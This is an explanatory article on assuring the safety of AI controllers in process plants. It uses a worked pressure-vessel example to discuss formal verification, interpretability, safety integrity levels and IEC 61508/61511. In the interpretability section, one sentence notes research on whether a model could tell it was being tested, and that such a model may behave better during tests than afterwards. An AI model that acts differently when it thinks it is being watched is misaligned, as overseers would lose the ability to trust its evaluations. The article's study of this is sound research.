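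In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules that keep the servers consistent. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and 12 of 555 known bugs sampled from four widely used unverified systems were in the corresponding parts. The totals aren't comparable, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. The study is also small and didn't cover bugs in the operating system or hardware. Still, it suggests that verification worked where the developers applied it, and that the remaining bugs clustered in the few hundred lines of code at the edges of the verified parts.

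For the vessel, those edges include the code that converts the sensor's electrical signal into kilopascals and the code that sends the command to the valve. An engineer with limited time for testing should probably start there.

The seven-line change also suggests an easy way to check a specification. An engineer can deliberately damage the verified program, for example by deleting the line that closes the feed valve, and run the verification again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification is incomplete. The researchers automated this kind of test, but it can only expose missing requirements that the program already meets, so it would not have revealed the blocked sensor line.

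### The HSE review of 34 incidents

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, has looked at how often specifications are to blame in industry. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) examines incidents involving control systems. The 2003 edition updates the references and guidance, but the analysis dates from 1995. As FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) explains, the booklet describes 12 incidents in detail, including fatal crushings, gas releases and an acid spill, and summarises another 22. HSE assigned each incident a primary cause according to the stage at which things went wrong:

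| Stage | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

FMLink gives only percentages, but these counts are the only whole numbers out of 34 that match them. In the 15 incidents in the top row, the specification was inadequate, so a proof that the program met it might not have helped. A proof might have caught some of the five design errors. It could also have caught faulty changes to a program after commissioning, if someone had repeated the proof after each change.

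The 44% figure is imprecise, since one incident more or less moves it by about three percentage points. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample of all control-system incidents, the true share could plausibly be between 29% and 61%. They probably weren't, since HSE's stated purpose was to raise awareness using preventable incidents. The figure also covers only systems that failed, so it doesn't measure how many specifications are wrong.

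Choosing a single primary cause is also partly a matter of judgement. When planning a successor study with more incidents, Bowell, Cleland and Emmet (2002) noted in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* that an engineer and a usability expert might assess the same incident differently and both be right. HSE still considers the original study's findings valid. They are good evidence that inadequate specifications are a common cause of failure, but the incidents predate today's machine learning, so the percentages shouldn't be used to predict how AI controllers will fail.

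### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to close these gaps by including the physical world in the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems with a quantitative safety guarantee that has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

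The world model doesn't have to be a complete description of the world. It has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and where possible it should err on the pessimistic side. Take the vessel's safety function, which closes the feed valve at a reading of 2,800 kPa. An engineer might use these limits:

1. The sensor reads at most 30 kPa too low, so the real pressure is at most 2,830 kPa when the safety function acts.
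2. The pressure rises by at most 20 kPa a second, and the valve is fully shut within 3 seconds. That adds at most 60 kPa, for a total of 2,890.
3. The liquid already in the vessel keeps reacting and adds at most 80 kPa, for a total of 2,970.

If every limit is correct, the pressure stays below 3,000 kPa whatever the feed network does, so the engineer doesn't need to predict the exact pressure. But a blocked sensor line could make the reading hundreds of kPa too low, and the argument would then fail at step 1.

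In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that strong guarantees of this kind are possible in the physical world. Proofs work on systems whose rules are fully stated, and we have no complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Dickson argues that even with those rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough models and data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection to proposals that would need a formal model of human biology, which he considers far beyond current science. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think this can replace other work on AI safety.

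Steve Omohundro, who supports the approach, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points in a reply but drew a different conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics, so the slow adoption of formal methods so far may be a poor guide to their future. For self-driving vehicles, he proposes a formal model of each relevant level, from computer chips to effects on society, such as criminals taking control of many vehicles to block roads. Manufacturers would publish certificates that a computer could check.

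In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a way to avoid relying on opaque networks. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into ordinary Python code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. The method can help engineers verify what a network has learned, but an engineer who applied it to the vessel's feed network would still need a model of the chemistry.

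Dickson's objection is strongest against guarantees that depend on detailed prediction. It is weaker against the three-step argument above, because a pessimistic limit on the rise in pressure doesn't require a complete theory of chemistry. The harder problem is knowing that the list of dangers is complete. An engineer who thinks of blocked lines can add them to the world model, estimate how often they occur, and accept a guarantee that holds only with a certain probability. But nobody can prove that the list includes every contaminant that might arrive in the future. This uncertainty is manageable for one vessel when similar designs have been operated for decades. It is much harder to manage for a general AI system that can affect people in unlimited ways.

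### What the test programmes did in 2025 and 2026

The largest public test of the idea has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Nine teams began work on quantitative guarantees for areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). One Oxford team chose Britain's electricity grid, where AI could coordinate millions of car chargers, heat pumps and batteries. Grid operators had not adopted this kind of coordination because it came without safety guarantees. The team planned to write rigorous safety specifications and a set of test problems, which suggests that the field did not yet have adequate ones.

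ARIA had planned to fund a separate effort to build a general-purpose workflow for producing safeguarded AI, but by November 2025 it had stopped selecting a team for this (ARIA, 2025). It also expanded its work on mathematical tools beyond a narrow focus on controlling physical systems to include checking software and hardware. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* keeps control of physical systems as a possible application, and lists "What systems and behaviours are we able to model formally?" as a research question.

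The new priorities favour areas where engineers designed the system they have to model and can state its rules exactly. ARIA did not present the change as a negative result, and it doesn't show that guarantees about physical plants are impossible.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that a Google DeepMind team used AI agents to verify encryption code from the messaging app Signal. The team checked the compiled program that the processor runs, so they didn't have to trust the software that translates source code into machine instructions. The agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof for this step and flagged 1% of the code for people to review. The project took just four weeks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, and covered only parts of the protocol. The verification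 correctly failed when the team tried it on older versions of Signal with known flaws.

The DeepMind team's proof depends on a mathematical model of the processor's instructions, which have exact published definitions. For a comparable proof about the vessel, an engineer would first need to know how fast a contaminated batch can raise the pressure. AI agents that write proofs can't get that number without measurements from the plant or the laboratory.

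## Interpretability: what a person can understand of the system

An engineer who can see how a controller reaches its decisions has a better chance of noticing what its specification leaves out. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that people ask for interpretability when a system's formal goal misses something they care about. One example is a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death. It predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care, making the prediction false.

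An accuracy score couldn't reveal this problem, because the model fitted its data. A doctor who saw the effect of asthma in the model would probably have spotted the problem at once. The vessel's feed network could learn a similar mistake. If operators always turn up the cooling for unusually dense batches, the plant's log will record low pressure for those batches, and a network trained on the log may learn to feed them faster.

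### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Lipton found that researchers used the word for several different things, often without saying which. Four of them matter for a controller:

- *Carrying out the whole computation.* A person can take the inputs and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. Researchers call this simulatability.
- *Reading each part.* Every input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning, such as "this number is how far the feed drops for each extra kPa".
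- *Tracing internal mechanisms.* Researchers study a trained network to work out what method it has learned. This is mechanistic interpretability.
- *Getting an explanation afterwards.* A person receives a reason for a decision, such as a sentence or a list of the sensors that mattered most, without necessarily learning how the system works.

Someone who can carry out the whole computation can also predict the system's exact action, as long as they have the inputs and finish before the system acts. Suppose a controller sets the feed to 500 − 0.2 × (P − 2,000) litres an hour, where P is the pressure in kPa. At 2,400 kPa, an operator can predict a feed of 420 litres an hour by doing the same calculation.

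An explanation given afterwards may not help anyone predict what the system will do. If the screen reads "feed reduced because the temperature rose", the operator still doesn't know how big a rise triggers a reduction, or whether the controller would have done the same with the pressure falling. The explanation may also be wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the moves in a game and a second model learned to produce the explanations human players had given. The second model's output could sound convincing even when the first had chosen the move for some other reason.

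Explanations based on a controller's real calculations can mislead too. One common method lists the inputs that would change the output most if they changed slightly. Suppose pressure has no effect on a controller's output up to 2,600 kPa, but above that the controller cuts the feed sharply. At 2,599 kPa, a tiny change in pressure makes no difference, so the method omits pressure from the list, even though a rise of 2 kPa would trigger the cut.

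### Rudin's rule and Lipton's doubts

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can understand, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them later. If an explanation matched a network on every possible input, the engineer could use it as the controller in place of the network. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the engineer may not know when.

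Rudin later proposed that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) acknowledges that under this rule, black boxes would rarely if ever be used for such decisions. The proof is very hard to provide, because an engineer who has tried ten interpretable models and found them all less accurate has not shown that an eleventh would be too.

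Lipton shares Rudin's distrust of explanations given afterwards, but warns against giving up accuracy just because an institution is prejudiced against new methods. He also doubts that the models people usually call interpretable really are. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and its weights can mislead even though they look easy to read. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who doesn't know this could conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

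I would expect the same problem with the vessel.

 A linear feed controller might have a positive weight on temperature simply because another weight, on pressure, already accounts for the danger.

### SHRDLU: simple rules, complicated program

Lipton also points out that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to understand than a small neural network. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. A tree that asks 20 questions before each decision can have 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible endings. An operator can follow any one decision in a minute or two, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that if a model has a very large number of simple rules, a person can't work out its decision by thought alone.

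SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, adds a further difficulty, because its rules constantly affected one another. A person typed English sentences, and the program moved simulated toy blocks on a table or answered questions about them. Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, sets out many of its procedures. This is the one for clearing the top of a block:

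1. Check whether the block supports anything.
2. If it does, get rid of that object and go back to step 1.
3. If it doesn't, record that the top is clear.

Anyone can follow this, but "get rid of" is another procedure, which calls a third one to put the object somewhere else. Word meanings and grammar were procedures as well. For example, "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two meanings. The program first grouped the words "the blue pyramid on the block" and looked for such a pyramid in the scene. When it found none, it tried another grouping. Someone who knew all the grammar rules would still have needed to know where the blocks were to predict how the program would read the sentence.

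Winograd considered this interaction the most important element of the system. He wrote that nobody could understand language by studying grammar and meaning separately, and the same was true of his program. *The problem with SHRDLU*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, criticizes the program for mixing language processing with planning, which made it hard to draw general lessons from it.

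In the same lectures, Winograd said that anyone who adds knowledge to a realistic system has to consider how the new knowledge will interact with what is already there. He also said that even the original programmer needs the computer to store notes about the program, because the details fade from memory, "as they must in any large system".

SHRDLU could explain its past actions accurately because it drew its answers from a record of the goals that had produced those actions. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a conversation in which a person asks why the program picked up a pyramid and then keeps asking why. The program answers that it picked up the pyramid to get rid of it, that it did this to clear a red cube, that it cleared the cube to put it on a green one, and that it did that to build a stack, which the person had asked for.

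But the program couldn't explain its own limits. When the person asked whether a pyramid could support another, it replied that it didn't know. It then tried to stack two pyramids when told to, and failed. Winograd notes that SHRDLU had no way to examine its own programs, even though they determined what it could do.

### Chess endgame tables: correct moves without usable reasons

A chess endgame table gives the best possible result for every position with a particular set of pieces. A computer builds one by working backwards:

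1. It lists every arrangement of the pieces, with each side to move. For a king and rook against a king, there are at most 64<sup>3</sup> × 2 = 524,288.
2. It marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move.
3. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
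5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. The remaining legal positions are draws.

The computer also records how many moves each win takes. The table gives the same result every time, and anyone can check an entry by comparing it with the entries for the positions one move later. A beginner can understand how the computer made the table. But if a player asks why the king should go to one square instead of another, the table may show only that one move wins in 31 moves and the other in 34. In some endings with seven pieces, the fastest win takes more than 500 moves, and even grandmasters can't explain many of those moves.

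People can still learn something from a table. In the late 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook, while a computer defended using a table made by the programmer Ken Thompson. The starting position was a win in 31 moves, but Browne failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allowed. He studied the ending, tried again, and won just within the limit.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to make such learning easier. They developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself without human supervision, and chose positions that illustrated each concept. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts and got better at solving these positions.

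The study had only four participants, so it can't show how well other players would learn. But it does show that some of what a network has learned can be useful to experts even if they can't follow its calculations. A grandmaster who has learned one of these concepts still can't work out AlphaZero's next move in most positions. Similarly, the vessel's engineers might learn from the feed network that a certain pattern of temperatures comes before a surge in pressure, but still be unable to predict the network's set points.

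### When people could see the model but missed its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing inside a model helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. The other four saw a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment, and they saw either its weights or only its predictions. The researchers built the models so that they gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the test apartments. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the model was presented.

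The two-feature model added $350,000 to an apartment's predicted price for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who could see these numbers were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

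One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the model's prediction, which was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't, even though the weights showed exactly where the error came from. The later experiments changed the conditions:

| Experiment | People | What changed | Were people who saw the weights worse at correcting this kind of error? |
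|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | First version | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the weights gave them too much to look at. The results of the last two experiments fit this explanation, as does the finding that people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions in the first two experiments.

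The participants were members of the public using one simple model. Plant operators who see the same controller every day might do better. Even so, a warning that the batch is denser than any in the training data might be more useful in the vessel's control room than a permanent display of the network's workings.

### Tracing mechanisms in trained networks

The weights of a two-feature model are easy to read, but a single parameter of a large network usually means nothing by itself. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore have to find meaningful parts first. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps: divide the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

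In one success, researchers studied a small network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and worked out its method. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. People usually add first and then subtract 12. The network instead used a method based on waves, which treats each number as an angle. If each hour is 30 degrees, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which points in the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A network can combine the angles using standard formulas for sines and cosines.

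Larger networks are much harder to divide into parts that a person can understand. A single neuron, a unit that computes one number, often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few patterns from a long list, in the hope that each pattern has one clear meaning.

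Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the field was still far from achieving most of its goals. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it better. Someone could therefore meet this definition without being able to predict what the network will do.

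Some researchers have since concentrated on those practical goals. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains that his team now favours work it can test on today's models. One of his examples is Anthropic's research on whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than afterwards. The tools are still changing. In *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), Anthropic describes a new type of sparse autoencoder but asks readers to treat the results like early experiments shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

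The vessel's feed network is far smaller than a language model, and most of its inputs are familiar quantities such as temperature, so its mechanisms should be easier to trace. But an engineer who has found the mechanism behind its normal behaviour may have missed another that matters only for rare combinations of readings.

### Controllers that people can read

An engineer could also replace the feed network with something readable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes two ways to keep a prediction model simple enough for a person to inspect as a whole. One is to limit the number of questions in a decision tree, and the other is to have a computer search for a short formula that fits the data. An engineer can apply either method to the feed network by recording its readings and set points and fitting a tree or formula to them. The result might look like this:

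1. If the pressure is above 2,600 kPa, feed 200 litres an hour.
2. Otherwise, if the temperature is above 180 °C, feed 320 litres an hour.
3. Otherwise, feed 450 litres an hour.

The engineer could type these rules into the PLC almost word for word. They would also be easy to verify. For example, the feed can never exceed 450 litres an hour, because no rule allows it.

The rules would probably reduce output slightly. If the network averaged 440 litres an hour in a simulation and the rules averaged 425, the plant's feed rate would fall by about 3%. The engineer would have to measure the loss for the actual plant, because a readable controller may perform almost as well as a network in one plant and much worse in another.

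Simple rules can also cause problems that the network didn't have. When the pressure hovers around 2,600 kPa, these rules could switch the feed back and forth between 450 and 200 every minute. The engineer could smooth the change with a short formula, such as 450 − 1.25 × (P − 2,400) between 2,400 and 2,600 kPa, which falls steadily from 450 to 200.

A controller also affects its own future readings. If the rules feed slightly more than the network did, the vessel may reach pressures that never appeared in the network's log, so the rules were not fitted to any examples at those pressures. The engineer can run the rules in a simulation, record what the network would have done in each new situation, and refit the rules with these examples included. This makes the rules a better copy of the network, including any mistakes it makes.

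### How an engineer can use interpretability

Despite their results, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give an example of how reading a model can reveal hazards. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after they saw from the model's weights that it would overprice extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The vessel's engineer could do the same with a readable feed controller. If the controller raises the feed for dense batches, the engineer can simulate a batch that is dense because of a contaminant and see how high the pressure goes. Unlike an operator watching a live screen, the engineer has time to study each rule and look for inputs that would make it fail.

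Interpretability also helps people diagnose faults. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey which found that organisations often use explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. Suppose the feed drops every sunny afternoon. If the engineer can trace the drop to one temperature reading, they may find that the sensor is in direct sunlight. They can confirm this by shading the sensor, so the explanation is useful even if it came from a method that is sometimes wrong.

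Reading a controller's rules can also lead an engineer to question its specification. Suppose the rules keep raising the feed until the pressure reaches 2,790 kPa, just below the 2,800 kPa at which the safety function closes the shut-off valve. This doesn't violate a specification that only requires the pressure to stay below 3,000 kPa. But an engineer who sees the rule may decide that the controller should keep the pressure well below 2,800 kPa, and add that requirement to the specification.

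## How a safety claim is built in industrial control

An engineer who adds a requirement to the vessel's specification also has to decide how reliably the plant must meet it and what evidence would be enough to show that it does. Two related international standards guide these decisions. Makers of safety equipment use IEC 61508, which covers every industry, and the companies that design and run process plants use IEC 61511. The result is a safety claim, a statement that a named hazard will occur no more often than a given rate under given conditions, with the reasons for believing it.

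Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains the method. In outline, the engineers:

1. identify the hazards
2. set a tolerable rate for each one
3. divide the necessary risk reduction among safety functions and other protection
4. give each safety function an integrity level
5. show that the protection is independent, reliable and soundly developed.

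### Finding hazards and setting a tolerable rate

Engineers often use a workshop called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to look for hazards. People who design, run and maintain the plant go through it section by section, combining a quantity such as flow or pressure with a prompt such as "no", "more" or "reverse". For the vessel, "more flow" should lead them to ask what happens if the network sets the feed too high, and "other than" might make someone think of a contaminated batch. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) also tells them to consider start-up, shutdown, maintenance and human error. If nobody thinks of a hazard, it gets no safety function, however good the later calculations are.

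Setting a tolerable rate is uncomfortable because, as Lundteigen notes, it implies that some deaths or injuries are acceptable. The offshore oil and gas industry often accepts the loss of a main safety feature, such as escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. It typically sets a limit ten times stricter for each event that could cause such a loss. Suppose the vessel's owner accepts one overpressure in 10,000 years, or 10<sup>−4</sup> a year. Under British safety law, the owner would have to reduce the risk further unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

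### The four integrity levels

A demand is an event in which the plant leaves its normal limits and a safety function must act. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the function then fails. The standards divide this probability into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> | 10 to 100 |
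| SIL 2 | 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup> | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to one safety function, including its sensor, logic and valve, not to a whole plant. Because SIL 4 is so hard to achieve and maintain, the IEC tells process companies to avoid it where they reasonably can. It suggests changing the process or adding another layer of protection instead.

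Suppose the vessel has 0.1 demands a year, or one every ten years on average, and its safety function fails on one demand in 1,000. Then:

0.1 demands a year × 10<sup>−3</sup> = 10<sup>−4</sup> hazardous events a year

This just meets the owner's limit. A probability of exactly 10<sup>−3</sup> is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and Lundteigen takes the stricter level in such cases. SIL 3 also normally requires hardware that still works after one fault, so the vessel would probably need a second pressure sensor and a second shut-off valve.

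The owner could instead use two kinds of protection. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a tank has one demand a year. An electronic safety function fails on 1% of demands, and a mechanical relief valve fails on 10% of those, which leaves one hazardous event in 1,000 years. The relief valve gets no integrity level, because these standards don't cover purely mechanical equipment.

The failure probability depends partly on how often staff test the equipment. Suppose the parts of the safety function together develop a hidden dangerous fault once in 500 years, and staff test the function every year. A hidden fault lasts half a year on average before a test finds it, so the function is out of action for 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001 of the time. Testing every two years would double that fraction.

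This calculation suits functions that face less than one demand a year. For more frequent demands, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour, which has its own set of bands for the four levels.

### How little credit the ordinary controller gets

The feed network and the PLC that carries out its commands belong to the vessel's ordinary control system. Unless the owner builds that system to the safety standards, IEC limits what an engineer may assume about it in two ways:

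- *As a cause of demands.* The engineer may not assume that its dangerous failures occur less often than 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is 0.088 a year, or about once in eleven years.
- *As protection.* The engineer may not assume that it reduces a risk by a factor of ten or more. Lundteigen allows even this credit only if the control system did not cause the demand.

These limits appear in the 2003 edition and remain in force. The current text dates from 2016, with an amendment from 2017, and IEC included it unchanged in its *Functional safety* (2026) collection. In a podcast on the current standard, the consultancy Kenexis says the hourly limit is probably the standard's "most argued-over sentence".

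For a safety function that operates continuously, 10<sup>−5</sup> dangerous failures an hour is the upper limit of the SIL 1 range. A supplier who claims a lower rate for an ordinary controller is therefore claiming at least SIL 1 performance, and has to develop and document the controller as safety equipment to justify that claim.

Both limits apply whatever technology the controller uses. Suppose one supplier offers a network to control the feed that always gives the same output for the same input, has readable rules, and comes with a proof that the set point stays below 500 litres an hour. Another supplier offers a network with none of these properties. If neither supplier has followed the safety standards, an engineer may not assume a failure rate below 0.088 a year for either controller. The first may well cause fewer shutdowns and make the plant safer in practice, but the engineer can't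 use that to justify a weaker safety function.

The limits don't guarantee that a controller performs as well as the engineer assumes. A network that runs the vessel at 2,790 kPa to increase output could easily cause a demand every two years, or 0.5 a year. The hazard rate would then rise to 5 × 10<sup>−4</sup> a year, five times the owner's limit, even though the safety function had not changed.

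The vessel's figure of 0.1 demands a year is also optimistic. If the control system accounts for 0.088 of it, only 0.012 remains for all other causes, including cooling failures and contaminated batches. An engineer who thinks the cooling fails once every 20 years should add 0.05 and look for more protection.

### Independence between control and protection

The multiplication in the hazard-rate calculation is valid only if the cause of the demand doesn't also make the safety function more likely to fail. Suppose the feed network and the safety function shared one pressure sensor, and a blocked sensor line caused 1% of demands. The blockage would produce a low reading, so the network would raise the feed and the safety function would do nothing. The safety function would fail on all of that 1% and on one in 1,000 of the other demands, or about 1.1% of all demands. The hazard rate would be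 about 0.0011 a year, eleven times the owner's limit.

IEC requires engineers to look for common causes of failure, both between the control system and the protection and between different kinds of protection. One of its examples is material that could plug both a relief valve and the safety system's sensors. Separate sensors make the vessel safer, but the same sticky residue could block the lines to both. If the failure of a shared device could create a demand on the protection, IEC requires further analysis to show that the overall risk is still acceptable.

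### How much testing a failure probability needs

An engineer could try to establish the failure probability by testing the safety function on many demands. Suppose the true probability of failure is p. The chance that the function passes n independent tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 99% confident that the probability is below p, the engineer needs enough tests that a function with a failure probability of p would have at most a 1% chance of passing them all:

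(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.01, so n is about 4.6/p

The 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100. This gives the following numbers for the vessel, assuming one real demand every ten years or one simulated demand every five minutes:

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free demands | Time with real demands | Time in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−1</sup> | 44 | 440 years | 4 hours |
| 10<sup>−2</sup> | 459 | 4,590 years | 38 hours |
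| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 4,603 | 46,030 years | 16 days |
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 46,050 | 460,500 years | 160 days |

One failure during the tests raises the required number of demands to about 6.6/p, or 66,000 for p = 10<sup>−4</sup>, even if the engineer attributes the failure to chance. If the engineer changes the design to fix the fault, the count must start again.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

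- The test demands occur in the same proportions as real ones.
- Each test is independent of the others.
- The system and its surroundings stay the same during and after the tests.
- The tester notices every failure.

The assumption that each kind of demand is as common in the tests as in real operation is usually the hardest to justify. Suppose contaminated batches cause one real demand in 500, and the safety function always fails on them because the reaction is too fast. Its true failure probability is then at least 0.002. If the simulator doesn't include contaminated batches, the function could pass all 46,050 tests, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the probability is below 0.0001.

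Determinism keeps earlier test passes valid, but it also means that running the same test 46,050 times gives no more information than running it once. The engineer therefore needs 46,050 situations drawn independently from the range that the plant could produce.

The owner can use the same arithmetic to check how often the feed network causes demands. If demands arrive at random at a constant rate, the owner needs 46 years without a demand to be 99% confident that the rate is below 0.1 a year. A supplier with 46 similar vessels could collect this evidence in one year if they all used the same version of the network. After retraining the network, the supplier would need new evidence or a good argument that the old evidence still applied.

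### Determinism, proofs and readable logic as evidence

Even perfect hardware data wouldn't cover systematic failures such as programming mistakes, whose rates engineers can't reliably calculate. The standards therefore require stricter development methods at higher integrity levels, and the four properties count as evidence for this part of the safety claim.

Readable logic allows other people to find mistakes. IEC 61508 highly recommends programming languages that let developers avoid features that are hard to check, such as unconditional jumps and procedures that call themselves. Lundteigen gives the example of a safety controller from the engineering company ABB. For functions up to SIL 3, programmers can use diagrams of connected blocks or a text language without loops. These restrictions make programs easier to read and verify, and make the longest possible scan time easier to calculate.

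The standard doesn't require formal proof, even at SIL 4. In the table that Lundteigen adapts for hardware design, formal methods are one of six options, along with simulation, checklists and inspections, and developers must choose at least one. However, IEC 61511 does require an independent functional safety assessment before the plant starts up, in which reviewers check a sample of the documents and question the people who did the work.

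Timing determinism matters because engineers must specify a response time for every safety function. The limits used earlier for the vessel allow for a sensor error of 30 kPa and a further rise of 80 kPa after the valve shuts. If the function acts at a reading of 2,800 kPa, the real pressure may already be 2,830 kPa, and the valve must shut before it reaches 2,920 kPa. At 20 kPa a second, that leaves 4.5 seconds. The PLC takes at most 40 milliseconds, less than 1% of this, while the valve may take 3 seconds. Making the PLC faster would therefore hardly help, although it must still respond within a known time.

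The specification also sets the pressure at which the function acts, the safe state it must reach, and how people can bypass it. Once the function has shut the valve, it normally has to keep it shut until someone resets the function. These rules make the function predictable at the level of limits.

Reviewers judge whether this evidence as a whole is strong enough for the integrity level, because there is no agreed way to convert any of it into a probability of failure. A proof makes one kind of mistake less likely, but an engineer can't say that it cuts the probability of failure by a factor of ten, or that readable code cuts it by a factor of three.

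Engineers once raised similar objections to PLCs. Lundteigen explains that before the 1980s, safety systems used electrical relays. When computers arrived, critics argued that relays were easier to understand and verify, that software could hide faults for years, and that people could change it too easily. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, provided a disciplined way to use software for safety. A similar solution may emerge for neural networks, but the earlier one relied on keeping programs simple enough to read and check, which would rule out most large networks.

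### AI in IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Lundteigen writes that it doesn't permit AI, but *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, describes its advice as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and neutral at SIL 1. By Lundteigen's definition, a developer may still use a "not recommended" method with a justification, so that advice would strongly discourage AI without banning it.

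Lundteigen explains the discouragement with four goals that the standard sets for software:

- *Correctness of the specification.* Developers specify a trained network partly through its training data, so there is no exact statement to verify it against.
- *Freedom from design faults.* Reviewers can't inspect what the network has learned in the way they inspect ordinary code.
- *Simplicity and understandability.* The function must be simple enough for people to verify it fully, and trained networks aren't very transparent.
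- *Predictability.* The system must do what its specification requires on every demand, and a network may behave unexpectedly if its training data was incomplete.

The first two goals concern verifiability, and the third concerns interpretability, mainly because it makes verification possible. Determinism isn't one of the four goals, and a network that repeats its outputs exactly could still fail all of them.

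IEC lists the third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), as still in development. National committees finished voting on it on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date.

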